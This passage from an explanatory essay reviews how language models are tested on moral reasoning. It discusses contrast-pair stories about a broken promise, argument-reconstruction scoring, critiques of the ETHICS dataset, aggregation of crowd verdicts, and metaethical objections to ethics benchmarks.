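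A good trace also doesn't prove that the reasoning in it produced the verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper among their 69 that tested whether a model's justifications were the real grounds for its verdicts. A contrast pair can partly check this. Suppose a model condemns Maya in case 5 and explains that she broke a promise from which Tom had not released her. If it also condemns her in case 6, where he has released her, the missing release did not make the difference that the explanation implied. If the verdict changes, the explanation has passed one test, although the model may only be reacting to the words "needn't come".

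### Reconstructing an argument

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the RIET lab that uses arguments instead of verdicts on cases. The arguments come from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A model is given either the premises or the conclusion of an argument and must supply the other. In the standard version, it is also given the relevant passage.

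The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's claims that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct claims that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51, but a model can score in this range even if it always finds the right conclusion. Models often listed three to six conclusions when the answer key had one. If a model lists the correct conclusion and three others, its precision is 0.25, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.4.

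The scoring also mishandled conjunctions. One entry in the key was that deception and breaking promises are wrong. A model that gave the two halves as separate claims could score zero, even though together they are logically equivalent to the entry. This happened because the language model that graded the answers compared each half with the whole entry and found no match.

Kierans and colleagues then varied the instructions for five newer models:

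- Telling a model how many premises the argument had raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.510 to 0.662 on those questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.519 to 0.679.
- Asking for the single most likely conclusion helped GPT-5.1 but reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.200, since one wrong guess then lost everything.
- A short explanation of what counts as an argument helped most of the models.
- Removing the source passage barely hurt the scores and often raised them.

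They conclude that much of the apparent weakness came from the format of the answers. When all five models were given the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Some of that rise may have come from help with the task itself, and not only with the format. Someone who is told that an argument has exactly three premises knows when to stop looking for more, which is part of understanding the argument.

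The last result is the biggest problem for the test, because models that do as well without the passage probably remember these standard arguments. A high score may therefore show knowledge of philosophy more than an ability to reason with it. The grader also agreed only moderately with a human. No people have taken the test, so nobody knows what a good score is. Kierans and colleagues list these limits and call the work preliminary.

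### From a value to a verdict

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) divides moral reasoning into two steps. The first turns an abstract value into a precept for the situation, and the second checks whether the consequences of an action satisfy that precept. In one of the paper's scenarios, a terminally ill patient asks a doctor for help to die. If the value is sanctity, the precept could be to uphold the sanctity of life, and helping the patient to die does not satisfy it.

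They call the second step deductive, because it applies a given rule. The first is abductive, which here means looking for a precept such that anyone who followed it would be acting on the value. They model this first step on particularism, since the same value can support different precepts in different situations. In the promise table, the deductive step is looking up a row, and the abductive step is part of choosing the columns beforehand.

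The benchmark tests 18 open, non-reasoning models in two parts. In the first, they rate reasoning that GPT-4o models wrote and people have already graded. The best accuracy was 42% on the abductive step and 71% on the deductive step. Random guessing would score 20% on the abductive task, which has five possible labels, and 50% on the deductive task, which has two, so the gap doesn't show that abduction is harder.

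In the second part, the models write the reasoning themselves, and a trained classifier marks it as good or bad. Both steps now have two possible outcomes, and 17 of the 18 models did worse on the abductive one. Gemma 3 12B had the best score on both, with 80% on the abductive step and 98% on the other. This is better evidence for the gap, but the classifier was right only about 75% of the time on test examples, so it cannot establish that 98% of a model's arguments are sound. It may also favour reasoning that resembles the GPT-4o text it was trained on.

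Models that were good at judging arguments were usually good at writing them, but Phi 4 3.8B, for example, ranked much higher on one task than the other. A tester who wants to know whether a model can produce moral reasoning should therefore not rely on its ability to recognise such reasoning.

### Same factors, different theories

The ETHICS dataset sorts some of its questions by moral theory. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024) argues that this rests on a misunderstanding. The dataset assigns duties to deontology, pleasantness to utilitarianism and character to virtue ethics, but every plausible theory addresses all three. The theories differ in which of these they treat as fundamental and how they derive the rest.

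A rule utilitarian accepts rules because following them has good consequences, whereas Ross did not derive the duty to keep promises from its consequences. Both could accept the promise table, so no score on its eight stories could show which theory a model follows.

Hendrycks could accept most of this, since he argued for teaching models the factors because they stay much the same across theories. On that reading, ETHICS tests whether a model recognises considerations that every theory needs, and its only fault is that its categories have misleading names.

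A tester could also test structure by adding a factor that one theory treats as decisive and another does not, such as whether people would be better off if everyone followed the rule in question. *MOREBENCH* instead uses 150 scenarios in which a model must reason within one of five named theories. Models averaged 65.9% for Kantian deontology and 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% for Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements that self-interested people would make.

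Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin's second complaint is harder to answer by renaming the categories. They examined 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the three theory-based parts of ETHICS and found these problems:

- They disagreed with the label on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs.
- Another common fault was missing context, which affected 17% of the utilitarianism pairs and 8% of the deontology questions.
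- A model could answer 18% of the deontology questions just by knowing what is physically impossible.

A model that agreed completely with the two philosophers would score 81% on those utilitarianism pairs, so a model that scores 95% is better at predicting the crowd workers' judgements than the philosophers'. Philosophers may not be better judges of which of two events is more pleasant, but the deontology problem doesn't depend on whose judgement is better. If an excuse fails because it describes something impossible, the question tests knowledge of the world.

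### Whose verdicts?

Jiang and colleagues trained a model called Delphi on crowd workers' moral judgements. Talat and colleagues (2022) criticised this kind of work in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. One objection, as Snoswell and colleagues report it, is that crowd workers do not represent the people such a system affects. Better sampling could at least partly answer that objection.

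Snoswell and colleagues consider a deeper problem, which better sampling would not remove. Combining the views of consistent people can produce an inconsistent set of verdicts, as Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002. Suppose that three people all accept that breaking a promise is wrong if and only if the promise was binding and everyone was safe. They disagree about the facts of a case:

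| | Was the promise binding? | Was everyone safe? | Was breaking it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | yes | yes | yes |
| Second person | yes | no | no |
| Third person | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person applies the conjunction correctly, but the majority's answers violate it. A model trained to match the majority on every question would learn to answer that the promise was binding, that everyone was safe and that breaking the promise was not wrong.

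Stories built from factors reduce this problem, because the writer states the facts and readers supply only the verdict. But readers can still disagree about whether the facts amount to a binding promise.

Kilov and colleagues object to any attempt to match human verdicts. A program that predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, and nobody would say that it understood arithmetic. The comparison is fair to systems like Delphi, but mathematicians can check an answer by proof, whereas moral philosophers from Ross onwards have tested their theories partly against people's considered judgements about cases. Such judgements are evidence in ethics, even if a majority vote among hurried crowd workers is a poor way to collect them.

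### Could there be a benchmark for ethical AI?

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni go further, arguing that no benchmark could measure whether an AI system is ethical. They give three main reasons.

Many tests use moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem. Philosophers design these dilemmas to have no agreed answer, so that they bring out the tension between theories. A test that scores answers to them against survey results measures agreement with the survey. This is a good objection to grading models on trolley problems, but few people would call the ordinary broken promise in case 5 a dilemma. Testers can leave contested cases such as case 3 out of the score, or accept either answer.

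Their next argument is that a benchmark needs correct answers, so a benchmark for ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that the testers know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. LaCroix and Luccioni object to taking for granted that moral facts exist, a view called moral realism, especially when a company might advertise a high score as proof that its product is ethical. They do not claim that moral realism is false.

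Testers can best answer critics of moral benchmarks by claiming only that a model agrees with a stated set of verdicts. The critics grant that one could benchmark agreement with social conventions, though they add that conventions vary and that testers should say whose they are using. A tester can likewise publish the promise table and report that a model agrees with it in seven cases out of eight. That report is true or false whatever the nature of morality. Someone who rejects the table's verdicts can relabel the cases and compute a new score from the same answers.

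Finally, they argue that even if moral facts exist, no dataset can cover the endlessly many rare situations in the world, some of which will matter a great deal. This shows that no score can guarantee good behaviour everywhere. A score can still be informative, just as we can learn something about a driver from a driving test that covers very few roads.

Snoswell and colleagues also doubt that testers can find ground truth in ethics, except in extreme cases, but they would still test whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model keeps its verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Contrast pairs work well for testing whether a model treats similar cases alike. But someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, so the dispute about correct answers becomes a dispute about where the acceptable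 range ends.

### Changed details and awkward formats

A model that understands why an act is wrong should change its answer when the decisive detail changes, but not when only the wording does. Fitzgerald changed details in examples from Moral Stories, a collection of short narratives about norms, intentions, actions and consequences, and found that classifiers failed on the edited versions. Kilov and colleagues cite a related result by Albrecht and colleagues (2022), who found that language models that scored above people on ethics datasets reversed their verdicts when the researchers reworded a case without changing its moral content.

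Both results are evidence against treating a high average score as moral understanding. They aren't a reason to stop testing with stories built from factors, since controlled edits revealed the failures. The edits need the same checks as any contrast pair, or a flaw in the test may look like a failure by the model.

The Moral Scenarios part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, has a different fault. Each question contains two unrelated stories, and the model must choose whether both characters acted wrongly, only the first did, only the second did, or neither did. Each answer is a conjunction of two verdicts, so a model that judges single stories correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions right. A model can also judge both stories correctly but pick the wrong letter because it confuses "wrong, not wrong" with "not wrong,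 wrong", which is not a mistake about ethics.

A tester who wants to measure how well a model keeps several people's conduct apart should do so separately, though one could defend the format on the ground that a useful adviser needs this skill. A simple control would keep the two stories and the four answers but ask which of the stories takes place indoors. If a model does badly on that as well, the format explains at least part of its low moral score. Scoring contrast pairs jointly may look similar, but it has a purpose that the MMLU format lacks. The two stories in a pair differ in one factor, so getting both right shows something about how the model handles that factor.

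### What a factor-based score can support

These objections mostly concern broad claims, such as "this model reasons morally" or "this model is ethical". Narrower claims can survive them if the test includes the right evidence:

| Claim about a model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Its verdicts agree with a stated standard on a certain kind of story. | A published table or a named group of judges, and a score for each case |
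| It takes release into account when nobody is in danger. | Correct answers to both cases 5 and 6, in many different stories |
| It ignores details that don't matter. | The same verdict after changes to names, wording and order |
| It can find the relevant facts. | Correct verdicts when the same facts lie among irrelevant ones |
| It notices when a decisive fact is missing. | A question about release when the story doesn't say whether Tom has rung |
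| Its explanations match its verdicts. | Verdicts that change when the tester changes the facts it cites |

A model can satisfy one row and fail the next. Each claim also needs to be tested on enough stories, because a model that randomly guesses "wrong" or "not wrong" gets both stories in a pair right a quarter of the time. Even twenty correct pairs out of twenty don't rule out frequent errors, since a model that fails one pair in seven would get all twenty right about 5% of the time.
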